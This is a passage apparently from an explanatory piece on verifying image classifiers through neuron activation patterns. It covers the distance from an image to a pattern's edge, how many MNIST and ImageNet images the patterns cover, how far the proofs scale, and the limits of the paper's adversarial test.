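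Following a pattern doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes either. The region contains no differently labelled input, so an image x inside it can be at most its robustness radius ρ(x) from the region's edge. The training image with an adversarial example at distance 0.2 is therefore no more than 0.2 from the edge of any verified region that contains it, however far the region extends in other directions. The distance to the edge may be much smaller, since a change in one fixed neuron is enough to leave the pattern. For a first-layer neuron with input z and weights w, an L-infinity change of

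|z| / Σ|wᵢ|

can bring z to zero, provided the pixels have room to move that far. The smallest such value among the fixed first-layer neurons limits the distance to the edge.

Inputs that follow no pattern get no guarantee. At δ = 0.99, these include about a fifth of MNIST test images and probably a larger share of unusual handwriting, because the patterns reflect what most training images have in common. A system could pass such images to a person or run a verifier on them. Checking whether an image follows a pattern takes only one run of the network, so even a partial set of verified patterns could save many verifier calls.

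The largest obstacle is scale. The whole-space proofs on MNIST are for fully connected networks with at most 1,536 neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* also estimates patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers the paper examines, but states that verifying them is currently impossible. For five ImageNet classes, the patterns chosen with adversarial examples cover 23% to 41% of the test images.

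The paper reports a test instead of a proof. It attacks images that follow the pattern for their class, with 100 adversarial examples per image, and none of these examples still follows the original class's pattern. But a deployed system has only the label that the network assigns, so it would check the pattern for that label. If an altered photograph of a turtle gets the label "stone wall", the system would need to check whether it follows the pattern for stone walls, while the test shows only that it no longer follows the pattern for turtles.
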